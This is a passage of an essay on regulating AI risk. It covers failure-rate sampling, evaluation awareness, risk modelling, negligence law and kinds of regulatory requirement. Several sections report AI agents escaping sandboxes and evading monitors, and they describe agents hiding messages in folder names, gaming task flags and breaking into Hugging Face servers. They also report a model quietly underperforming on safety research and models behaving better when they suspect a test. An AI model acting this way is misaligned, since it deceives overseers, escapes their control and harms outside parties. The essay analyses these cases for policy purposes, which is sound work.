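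Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%. If a share s of the test requests is below some level of danger, the chance that at least one of n new requests is above it is 1 − s^n. For example, if one test request in 1,000 is above the level, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new requests will be too. The predictions were close to the truth at several levels of danger. This task was much easier than Jones and colleagues' task, because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split would usually have put rewordings of the same request in both groups.

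Researchers have tried to estimate much smaller probabilities, but only in very simple cases. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied the probability that a tiny model, with one to four layers, would choose a particular token as the most likely next one. These probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Some existing methods often failed to find any input that led to the token, and so estimated its probability as zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu found that the best method depended on which error the user considered worse. A regulator worried about catastrophe might prefer estimates that are usually too high, but would then get more false alarms.

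### When test results mislead

All these estimates assume that future queries will resemble the test queries. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose in 1 of every 100 conversations about babies but only 1 of every 100,000 about adults. If 0.1% of conversations are about babies, the overall rate is about 2 in 100,000. If the chatbot becomes popular with new parents and that share rises to 5%, the overall rate rises to about 51 in 100,000, even though the model hasn't changed. A developer who has measured the two rates separately can recalculate the total, but only after noticing that the users have changed. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may later find new uses for a model.

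The reviewer must also recognise failures. If a reviewer misses half of all dangerous answers, a clean test of 10,000 conversations gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. False alarms are a problem when failures are rare. If one conversation in a million contained a dangerous answer, a billion conversations would contain 1,000 of them, but a program that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 would also flag about a million safe answers. A conversation may also look harmless to any reviewer who does not know that the patient is a toddler.

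A developer that knows what it is looking for can still miss cases if its search leaves out relevant tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic examined about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. The search had left out some tests in which Claude also had internet access, and one of those contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as severe. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but searching for signs of internet access would not reveal a very different kind of harm.

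The model may also evade the reviewer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. An automated monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. A Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures for the weakest sandbox. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. When it did try, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

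Attackers choose queries to make the model fail, which breaks the assumption that queries are independent of failure. An attacker keeps trying until something works and then shares the wording. If a query has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting one, and changing the wording may be faster. Jones and colleagues' forecasts do not cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. For these attackers, the time and skill an expert needs to get a forbidden answer are more informative than the average failure rate. A regulator could measure this by hiring experts to try, although a criminal might be more patient or find a method the experts missed.

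### A model that suspects a test

An AI model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, unlike a bolt under a load test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技.

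A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

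Some evidence points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked awareness of being in a test to a particular choice in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

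If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the effect on its estimated failure rate could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100 runs when it does not suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 test runs, only 400 runs can reveal the problem, and the tester should expect about four failures, a measured rate of 4 in 10,000. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the true rate there would be about 25 times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

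Testers can report separately on the runs in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, but those runs may be unusual in other ways, and a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. A better check is to compare the test with a sample of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes using fixed tests for known risks alongside monitoring, simulated deployment and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. A regulator that wants evidence from real use before a full release could allow a small release first.

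### From failure rates to legal risk

Risk in the usual legal sense combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a failure rate alone does not measure it. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what a model can do. They want developers to write out the steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimate the probability of each step and the damage at the end. For hacking, the inputs would include the model's score on a test of hacking ability, how many criminals would use the model, and how well their targets could defend themselves.

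The same method works for the chatbot. Suppose it has a billion conversations a year, and a million of them, or one in 1,000, are about a dose. If one in 1,000 of those contains a dangerous answer, there are 1,000 dangerous answers. If one person in ten follows the advice, and one in twenty of those who do is seriously injured, the chatbot causes five serious injuries a year.

The developer can measure the first three numbers by counting and sampling. The share of people who follow the advice is harder to measure because most never report back. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the estimate ranges from one injury every two years to 25 a year. A survey of users might narrow that range, but measuring the chatbot's error rate more precisely would hardly change it.

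The steps may also depend on each other, which Touzet and colleagues think existing estimates tend to neglect. People who describe the patient carelessly may be both more likely to get a wrong answer and less likely to check it, just as one tsunami can disable several generators. In one arrangement they propose, developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set beforehand. They leave the choice of limits to policymakers.

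The EU's AI Act leaves open how to do such calculations. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, found that neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines gave a specific method. One difficulty is deciding which event the probability refers to. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 conversations, someone who has 100 conversations a year has about a 0.1% chance of receiving one each year. Across a billion conversations, the chatbot will give about 10,000 dangerous answers. A company could therefore truthfully call the danger to each user tiny even when a regulator is right that somebody will almost certainly be harmed.

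Severity is also hard to quantify when the harm is to a fundamental right, such as the right to a fair trial. Gasiola and colleagues think numbers can still help if the assessment starts from severity and weighs the harm against the system's purpose. But under the Act, companies can sometimes avoid strict duties by judging that their own product poses no significant risk. If they also choose how to calculate the risk, they can pick a method that produces the result they want, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking".

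A more ambitious proposal would update the estimate continuously while people use the system. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines risk as expected harm. Calculating this directly requires every possible outcome and its probability, which is the list in premise 1 of the argument against rules in advance. CENTRY instead predicts how an AI system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and uses the differences to infer how risky the system's data, hardware and model are. It does this without working through that list or directly observing harms or their probabilities. The data, hardware and model each have a risk budget, and CENTRY adjusts the system to keep the total risk within the limit.

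Banerjee and Raju prove that CENTRY stays within its budget under certain assumptions, but someone still has to decide how much harm each outcome does and how large the budget should be. If an operator supplied a scale that gave little weight to a poisoned toddler, CENTRY could stay within the budget while toddlers were in danger. The basic version also has no separate component for the system's users or the setting in which they use it, though Banerjee and Raju would allow others to add one. They describe the three components as a first approximation.

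### What a regulator could demand now

A regulator could already require a developer to measure how often a model fails in a particular way, as long as someone can describe and recognise the failure. China's standards do this by setting pass rates for tests. The developer would also have to state how it chose the queries, how many it used, and how often the reviewer misjudges an output.

| Quantity | What a regulator could expect |
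|---|---|
| Rate of a named failure in a test | A measurement with a margin of error |
| Rate of the same failure in ordinary use | A measurement, but only after at least a limited release |
| Chance that the next reported harm is of a new kind | A rough estimate, if people report harms consistently |
| Worst query among 100 times as many as in the test | A forecast, often right to within a factor of ten |
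| Proof before release that a model fails less than once in a billion uses | Not feasible by ordinary sampling; other methods would rest on untested extrapolation |
| Number of people who will try to use a model for a serious attack | Mostly a guess, with some help from crime and intelligence records |
| Total expected harm, including harms nobody has described | A guess |

For overdoses, these measurements are enough to write a useful rule without estimating total expected harm. A regulator could require the developer to have pharmacists check 10,000 randomly chosen conversations about doses every month, and to correct the chatbot if more than ten contained a dangerous answer.

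## Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the event

Pharmacists can check a chatbot's conversations for dangerous doses because overdoses are a known danger. The argument against writing rules in advance is stronger for dangers that depend on abilities no model has yet. If those abilities appear without warning, a regulator may be unable to name the harms they make possible until someone has suffered them.

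### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Developers improve language models partly by scaling them up, which means using larger networks, more data and more computing power. As models scale up, their average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not follow this smooth curve. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as unscrambling words, small models did barely better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. Nobody could have predicted this jump by extrapolating from the small models' results.

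In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model has to add two numbers whose sum has ten digits. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^10. As p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%. A researcher who accepts only perfect answers therefore sees a sudden jump where scoring each digit would show steady progress. In one large collection of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues found that two scoring methods that give no credit for near misses accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities.

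This is less reassuring for a regulator than it sounds, because many dangerous tasks are also all or nothing. A break-in that takes twenty steps fails if any step fails. If a model's success rate at each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the break-in rises from about 1% to 36%. The victims face a sudden danger even though the model's skill improved gradually, but an evaluator who had measured each step separately would have had some warning.

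Research published in 2025 suggests that general progress in AI is easier to forecast than particular abilities. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ranked software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. They found that the length of task the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth towards the end. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined individual tasks and found that performance improved predictably with scale in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

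Schaeffer and another group of colleagues explained part of why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. A model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the right answer and on how it divides the rest among the wrong ones, and that division is hard to predict. A regulator can therefore expect models to keep improving, but cannot rely on a trend curve to show which model will first be able to do a particular dangerous thing.

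### Unexpected abilities and expected dangers

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) treats this uncertainty as a reason to regulate. It describes an "unexpected capabilities problem", in which dangerous abilities arise unpredictably and developers may not notice them, even after release. For example, users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

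Howell starts from similar facts and prefers rules for particular uses. Anderljung and colleagues think such rules are valuable but would miss some of the most severe harms, because nobody knows beforehand who will use an unexpected ability, and criminals are harder to regulate than hospitals or banks. They want oversight to begin while a company is developing a model. The company would assess the risks before release and repeat the assessment if someone discovered an important new ability.

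Anderljung and colleagues could describe what a dangerous model might do, although they could not predict which model would become dangerous. They gave four examples: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control through deception. They thought the models available in 2023 did not yet appear to have abilities this dangerous. Two of the paper's six main authors worked at OpenAI, though they did not write on the company's behalf.

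In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, Kolt applies the term "black swan" to AI. Nassim Taleb popularised it for rare events with extreme effects that people explain afterwards as if they had been predictable. Kolt worries about automated systems that manipulate what people read, distort a society's values or destabilise its political institutions. Proposals at the time, including the EU AI Act, mainly addressed more immediate risks, so Kolt offers five principles for writing rules that prepare for rarer ones.

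Kolt cites COVID-19 as a lesson in the danger of overlooking such events. It also shows that whether an event is foreseeable depends on how specifically it is described. Nobody predicted that particular virus, but experts had warned for decades of a respiratory pandemic, and Taleb himself denied that the pandemic was a black swan. A government could have stockpiled masks without knowing which virus was coming.

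### The boy and the paraffin lamp

Under the law of negligence, someone who carelessly injures another person generally has to pay compensation only if a reasonable person could have foreseen that kind of harm. The exact way the harm happens need not be foreseeable.

The best-known example is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps nearby. A boy climbed down to explore. After he came out, he knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The Scottish courts rejected his claim because nobody could have foreseen an explosion. The House of Lords disagreed, holding that the workmen should have realised a child might get burned by playing with a lamp, and that it was no defence that the lamp had burned him in an unexpected way.

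The result depends on how a court describes the harm. *Chapter 8 Outline answers to essay questions* (Oxford University Press) explains that judges can define a "kind of damage" broadly or narrowly, and that policy may influence the choice. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, which an English court decided soon after *Hughes*, a cover slid into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A chemical reaction made the liquid erupt, and it burned a worker. The court refused compensation because it held that an eruption was different from a splash, though it could have described the harm more broadly as a foreseeable burn from hot liquid.

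Judges also know what happened, which can make an accident seem more foreseeable than it was. A regulator has to write a rule without that knowledge. But a rule that someone must always guard an open manhole would have protected the boy in Edinburgh, and a regulator could have written it without knowing that paraffin vapour can explode.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that it expected to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

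According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of these tasks. Some were impossible because the flaw in question could not be exploited. Agents stuck on such tasks discovered that they could leave each other messages by hiding words in folder names in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and they recognised that this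 was outside their task. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in both Artifactory and Hugging Face's software. OpenAI later reported that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. A regulator in June could hardly have predicted that hundreds of agents would break into another company to study a scoring rule that did not exist.

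METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how training had produced the behaviour. Their investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but not of what the company should have expected.

OpenAI's own timeline is more useful on that point. On 8 May an agent in training tried to get internet access through Artifactory and failed. On 26 May others succeeded, and around the same time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and the messages. On 26 June agents took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised no need to stop it. After Artifactory broke down on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents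 were back on the internet the next day and running commands on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

By the reasoning in *Hughes*, the kind of harm was foreseeable by then, even if the way it would happen was not, because agents had already escaped from their tests and taken control of a system they were not supposed to control.

The behaviour also seems to have grown gradually. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether misbehaviour emerged suddenly. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It also found a rise in complex cheating, which the training sometimes rewarded. OpenAI had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company says the system's current version would have alerted security staff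 more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it studied the incident and knew what to look for.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

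Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI says it learned of this from Hugging Face. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and then informed Hugging Face.

In Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during tests. This may help OpenAI argue that it was no more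 careless than its competitors, but it does not help show that the danger was unforeseeable, since OpenAI could have prepared for a challenge that every lab had identified. OpenAI has also conceded that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

The court may never apply the test from *Hughes*, because Bonta did not sue for negligence. He claims that OpenAI broke California's law against unfair business practices and created a public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta wants penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order to change the company's practices. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit over ChatGPT does include a negligence claim, according to PPC Land (2026), so a court there may have to decide which chatbot harms OpenAI should have foreseen.

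### Five incidents and the warnings before them

Some of those harms are psychological. At least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it encouraged paranoia. In a private lawsuit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards help. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. Anderljung and colleagues did not include this danger among their examples that year because they focused on threats to public safety.

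In another incident, a model did some of its work badly, possibly on purpose, and did not disclose it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when they were described as safety research, and about 16% on matching tasks described as research into making models more capable. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested models for hidden underperformance in *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* (October 2024).

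The table also lists two other incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Miles Brundage and colleagues had predicted in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that AI would automate much of the work of hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI described the other incident in July 2026, the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. In that incident, a model escaped from a sandbox and posted to the website GitHub.

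| Incident | Kind of harm | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots allegedly encourage delusions, lawsuits of 2025 and 2026 | Psychological harm | Østergaard, 2023 |
| Hackers use Claude against about thirty organisations, 2025 | Hacking with AI's help | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 |
| OpenAI model escapes a sandbox and posts to GitHub, 2026 | Evading human control | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 |
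| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 2026 | Hacking and evading human control | Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 |
| GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research, 2026 | Hidden underperformance | Benton and colleagues, 2024 |

In all five cases, somebody had described the kind of harm at least a year before the incident, but this is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. The cases are well known, not a random sample, and Downer's point about finding warnings after an accident applies to them. In 2024 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere combined 43 lists of AI risks into a database with more than 700 entries, and almost any incident would match one of them. The warnings also differed in prominence. Hacking was a standard concern in AI policy, but Østergaard's question appeared in a psychiatric journal, and a regulator who read only about catastrophic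 risks could easily have missed it.

### Is "loss of control" too broad?

Sceptics can object that categories such as "loss of control", which also appears in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, are too broad to guide anyone. A company required to prevent "loss of control" does not know whether to strengthen its sandbox, change its training or not build the model. If the category is broad enough, every accident will look foreseeable afterwards, as it would if judges in negligence cases asked only whether someone might get hurt.

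Sceptics can also point out that naming the danger did not prevent it. OpenAI employees helped write the 2023 paper that listed hacking and evading human control, and three years later OpenAI's agents did both. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws the company did not know about.

The reply is that a company can use even a broad category of harm to decide what to test and contain. OpenAI built a sandbox and monitors because it knew that agents might misbehave, although it had no list of the ways they could escape. Not all the gaps in these precautions came from a lack of foresight. The company already used monitors on much of its other work but left them off these tests. It later found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers use.

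Østergaard's question also suggests a test. A developer could have people play users with early signs of psychosis, and psychiatrists could count how often the chatbot agrees with claims such as "my neighbours are spying on me". This would help the developer compare two versions of the chatbot before releasing one, though it would not predict which user will come to harm.

A precaution against one kind of harm can make another harder to prevent. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with a model from a leading American lab, but the model's safeguards against hacking hindered the defenders, so they used a Chinese open model instead. A rule requiring developers to block all help with hacking might therefore have made this attack harder to stop.

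"Prevent loss of control" would be a poor rule, as the sceptics say, but a regulator can make the category more specific without predicting a particular attack. For example, a rule could require developers to monitor every test of a hacking model. If an agent reached a computer outside the test, they would have to stop the test until engineers had found and closed the route. OpenAI would have had to stop in late May, in late June and on 8 July, three days before its agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. The 8 July stop would have depended on the monitoring, because OpenAI did not notice that day that its agents were back on the internet. OpenAI has since adopted a similar rule for the most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

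## Kinds of rule that do not need a list

Legislators write most ordinary laws without a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities, although Premise 1 of the argument is that a rule written in advance presupposes one. They ban theft, for example, without listing everything that people might steal or estimating how often they will steal it.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a ban on vehicles in a park to explain why no legislator can settle every case in advance. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he observed that the ban clearly covers cars, buses and motorcycles, but perhaps not a child's electric toy car. More precise wording would settle that case but leave others open, because legislators cannot know every combination of facts that will arise. They also haven't decided what they want in cases they haven't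 imagined. The people who banned cars preferred quiet to the convenience of drivers, but they never compared quiet with a child's fun, so someone has to make that choice when a child brings a toy car to the park.

A rule can also cover a case that its drafters would have exempted. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that the legal scholar Lon Fuller asked whether a ban on vehicles in a park would apply to a working military truck that patriots wanted to mount there as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban applied without considering its purpose.

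A rule that a chatbot must never give dangerous advice about medicine doses has both problems. It clearly forbids telling a parent to give a toddler an adult dose, but it is unclear whether it covers a dose for a dog. A nursing teacher might ask for an example of bad advice for students to find the mistake in. The answer would contain a dangerous dose, but no patient would take it.

A park's ban on cars is useful even though its drafters cannot foresee every case. A sceptic can reply that toy cars are rare in parks, while a chatbot meets new cases all day. Hart agreed that people can anticipate more in some fields than in others, and described how legal systems adapt. A simple prohibition works for killing because few other facts would change our view of it, and legislators can name the main exceptions, such as self-defence. Where cases vary more, a legislature may set a broad aim, such as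 safe systems of work, and have a specialised agency write detailed rules for each industry. It may also require reasonable care and let the courts decide afterwards what that required.

### Who fills the gaps

In *Incomplete Law*, Pistor and Xu (2003) proposed a theory of who should make these later decisions. They call a law complete if it unambiguously specifies every harmful action, and they argue that no general law can be complete. For example, in the late nineteenth century, some Germans connected their homes to the electricity lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking a thing, and the German Supreme Court acquitted them because it did not consider electricity a thing. The legislature had to create a new offence in 1900. Broader wording avoids such gaps but is less clear. For instance, a law that makes careless people pay for the damage they cause does not specify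 which actions are careless.

Legislatures, courts and regulators can all fill gaps in the law. Legislatures are slow, and courts must wait for somebody to bring a case, usually after the harm is done. A regulator can watch an industry, investigate, change its rules and stop an activity before anyone gets hurt. But regulators cost money, and they sometimes stop harmless activities.

Pistor and Xu conclude that regulators do better than courts when they can identify types of action that tend to cause harm and the harm could spread to many people. Company directors can fail their shareholders in too many ways for a regulator to standardise, and the losses mostly stay within the company, so courts handle these cases. Medicines, nuclear plants and aircraft are different because an unlikely accident could kill many people. Nobody can specify beforehand which mistake in research, testing or manufacturing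 will make a drug dangerous, but a regulator who monitors all three may notice warning signs accumulating.

The hardest case is a potentially large harm when nobody yet knows which actions to forbid, and frontier AI fits this description fairly well. If people must wait for a court to rule, the law may not discourage the harmful actions in time. Pistor and Xu (2002), in *Law enforcement under incomplete law*, call this problem deterrence failure. They suggest letting a regulator extend its rules as evidence comes in, as American law has let the Securities and Exchange Commission do since the 1930s.

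The theory assumes that legislatures, courts and regulators all try to serve the public. It leaves out the capture of a regulator by its industry, which is one of the main fears of people who oppose new AI laws. Pistor and Xu consider capture a secondary problem because abolishing the regulator would not make the courts act any sooner, but a captured regulator might not act sooner either.

### Four forms of requirement

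A regulator with the power to fill gaps still has to decide what to require. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes rules that target a firm's planning, its actions or the results. A regulator can also use a fourth kind, which limits what a product can reach or do, however it behaves. The table applies all four to a steam boiler and a chatbot.

| Requirement | Boiler | Chatbot |
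|---|---|---|
| Prescribed design | The relief valve must have an opening of a set width | It must ask the patient's age and weight before giving a dose |
| Required performance | The valve must open at 10 bar | It may give at most 10 dangerous answers in 10,000 conversations about doses |
| Required management of risk | The factory must work out how the boiler could burst, act on the findings and keep records | The developer must investigate how users could get hurt, act on the findings and keep records |
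| Limits on reach | The boiler must stand in a separate building, away from the workers | It may not order medicine without a pharmacist's approval |

To prescribe a design, a regulator must know that the design works and that the products are similar enough for it to suit them all. A regulator who understands why boilers burst can require a valve without knowing how often they burst. Coglianese and Lazer expect prescribed designs to work best when firms use similar technology that changes slowly. Otherwise, the rule may be too strict for some firms and too lax for others, and may discourage all of them from inventing better designs.

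In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) consider it generally infeasible to prescribe designs for general-purpose AI, because developers build and train their models in different ways, small changes in the data can alter a model's behaviour, and no regulator could write enough instructions to cover every use. This is a strong objection to rules about how to build a neural network, but a weaker one to a rule for one known use. For example, a regulator could require a medical chatbot to ask for the patient's age, whatever kind of network it runs on.

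To write a performance rule, the regulator must name a result, measure it and decide how much is acceptable, but can leave the firm to deal with the causes. A limit on dangerous answers, for example, applies whether they come from bad training data or from confusing questions. The main weakness is that the rule misses harms the regulator does not measure. Coglianese and Crum imagine a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and later lets it answer questions about allergies. A test of how accurately the model passes orders to the kitchen would miss a wrong answer about allergies, which could kill a customer.

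Firms can also cheat on the test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, some produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that behaves better when its inputs resemble a test could mislead a regulator in the same way, even if nobody at the company intended it.

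Management-based regulation requires a firm to find, assess and control its own risks and to show that it has done so. Coglianese and Lazer describe how American regulators applied it to meat. Inspectors used to rely on the look and smell of carcasses, which do not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat may have to leave the factory before the results arrive. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture therefore told processors to chart every stage of production, identify what could contaminate the food and choose the points where they could control the danger. The firm sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature, checks and records whether it has met the limit, and corrects the process if it has not.

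The regulator can write this rule without knowing the hazards in a particular factory, because the firm has to list them. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the approach when harm is hard to measure and firms differ too much for one design to suit them all. Coglianese and Crum think it is arguably the only strategy that can handle the variety of general-purpose AI. Developers would have to think through a broad range of uses, test their models, let users report problems, and revise their plans as they learned more. But the regulator must know enough to recognise a poor analysis, and the approach fails if the firm overlooks a hazard or chooses not to look for hazards.

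Airports limit reach when they ban knives from aircraft cabins without listing what a passenger might do with one. The $500 limit on an AI agent's payments works the same way. The regulator needs to know which places, people or powers would let a system cause serious harm, and whether a barrier will hold. But barriers can fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did in 2026, and they block benefits as well as dangers. They also do little about harm that depends on a person's decision, since a chatbot that cannot order medicine can still tell a parent the wrong dose.

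None of these requirements depends on a complete list of outcomes with probabilities, so premise 1 is false as it stands. A weaker version is still true: to know whether a rule is worth its burdens, a regulator needs at least a rough idea of how much harm it will prevent. Coglianese and Lazer set that question aside and compare ways of reaching a goal already chosen. A regulator who makes pharmacists approve a chatbot's orders still has to judge whether the added safety justifies the delay for patients.

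### When to settle the details

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards by when someone decides what they require. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know before they set out how fast they may go. "Reasonable care" is a standard, because a court decides part of its meaning after the accident. Kaplow (1992) compares the costs of each in *Rules Versus Standards*. Writing a rule is expensive because someone has to study the problem first. A standard is cheaper to write, but every firm then has to guess what it requires, and courts have to study the problem as cases arise. A rule is therefore more likely to be worth the expense when the same question comes up often.

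Suppose it costs $2 million to study how chatbots should check a patient's age and to write a rule, and almost nothing for a developer to read it. Under a standard that just requires reasonable checks, each developer instead spends $20,000 on lawyers to predict what a court would consider reasonable. The rule pays for itself once 100 developers have needed the answer, but the standard is cheaper if only three ever will.

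This calculation depends on how often the question arises rather than how often the harm occurs. Break-ins by AI agents may be rare, but every time developers run a hacking test, they have to decide whether to monitor their agents. A rule about monitoring can therefore be worthwhile even if nobody can estimate the probability of a break-in.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A regulator can make a rule more detailed, for example by setting different speed limits for lorries, for wet roads and for streets near schools. This addresses the common complaint that rules are crude because they forbid some harmless acts and permit some harmful ones. Drivers would have more to learn, but they would still know the limits in advance.

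### Automated driving

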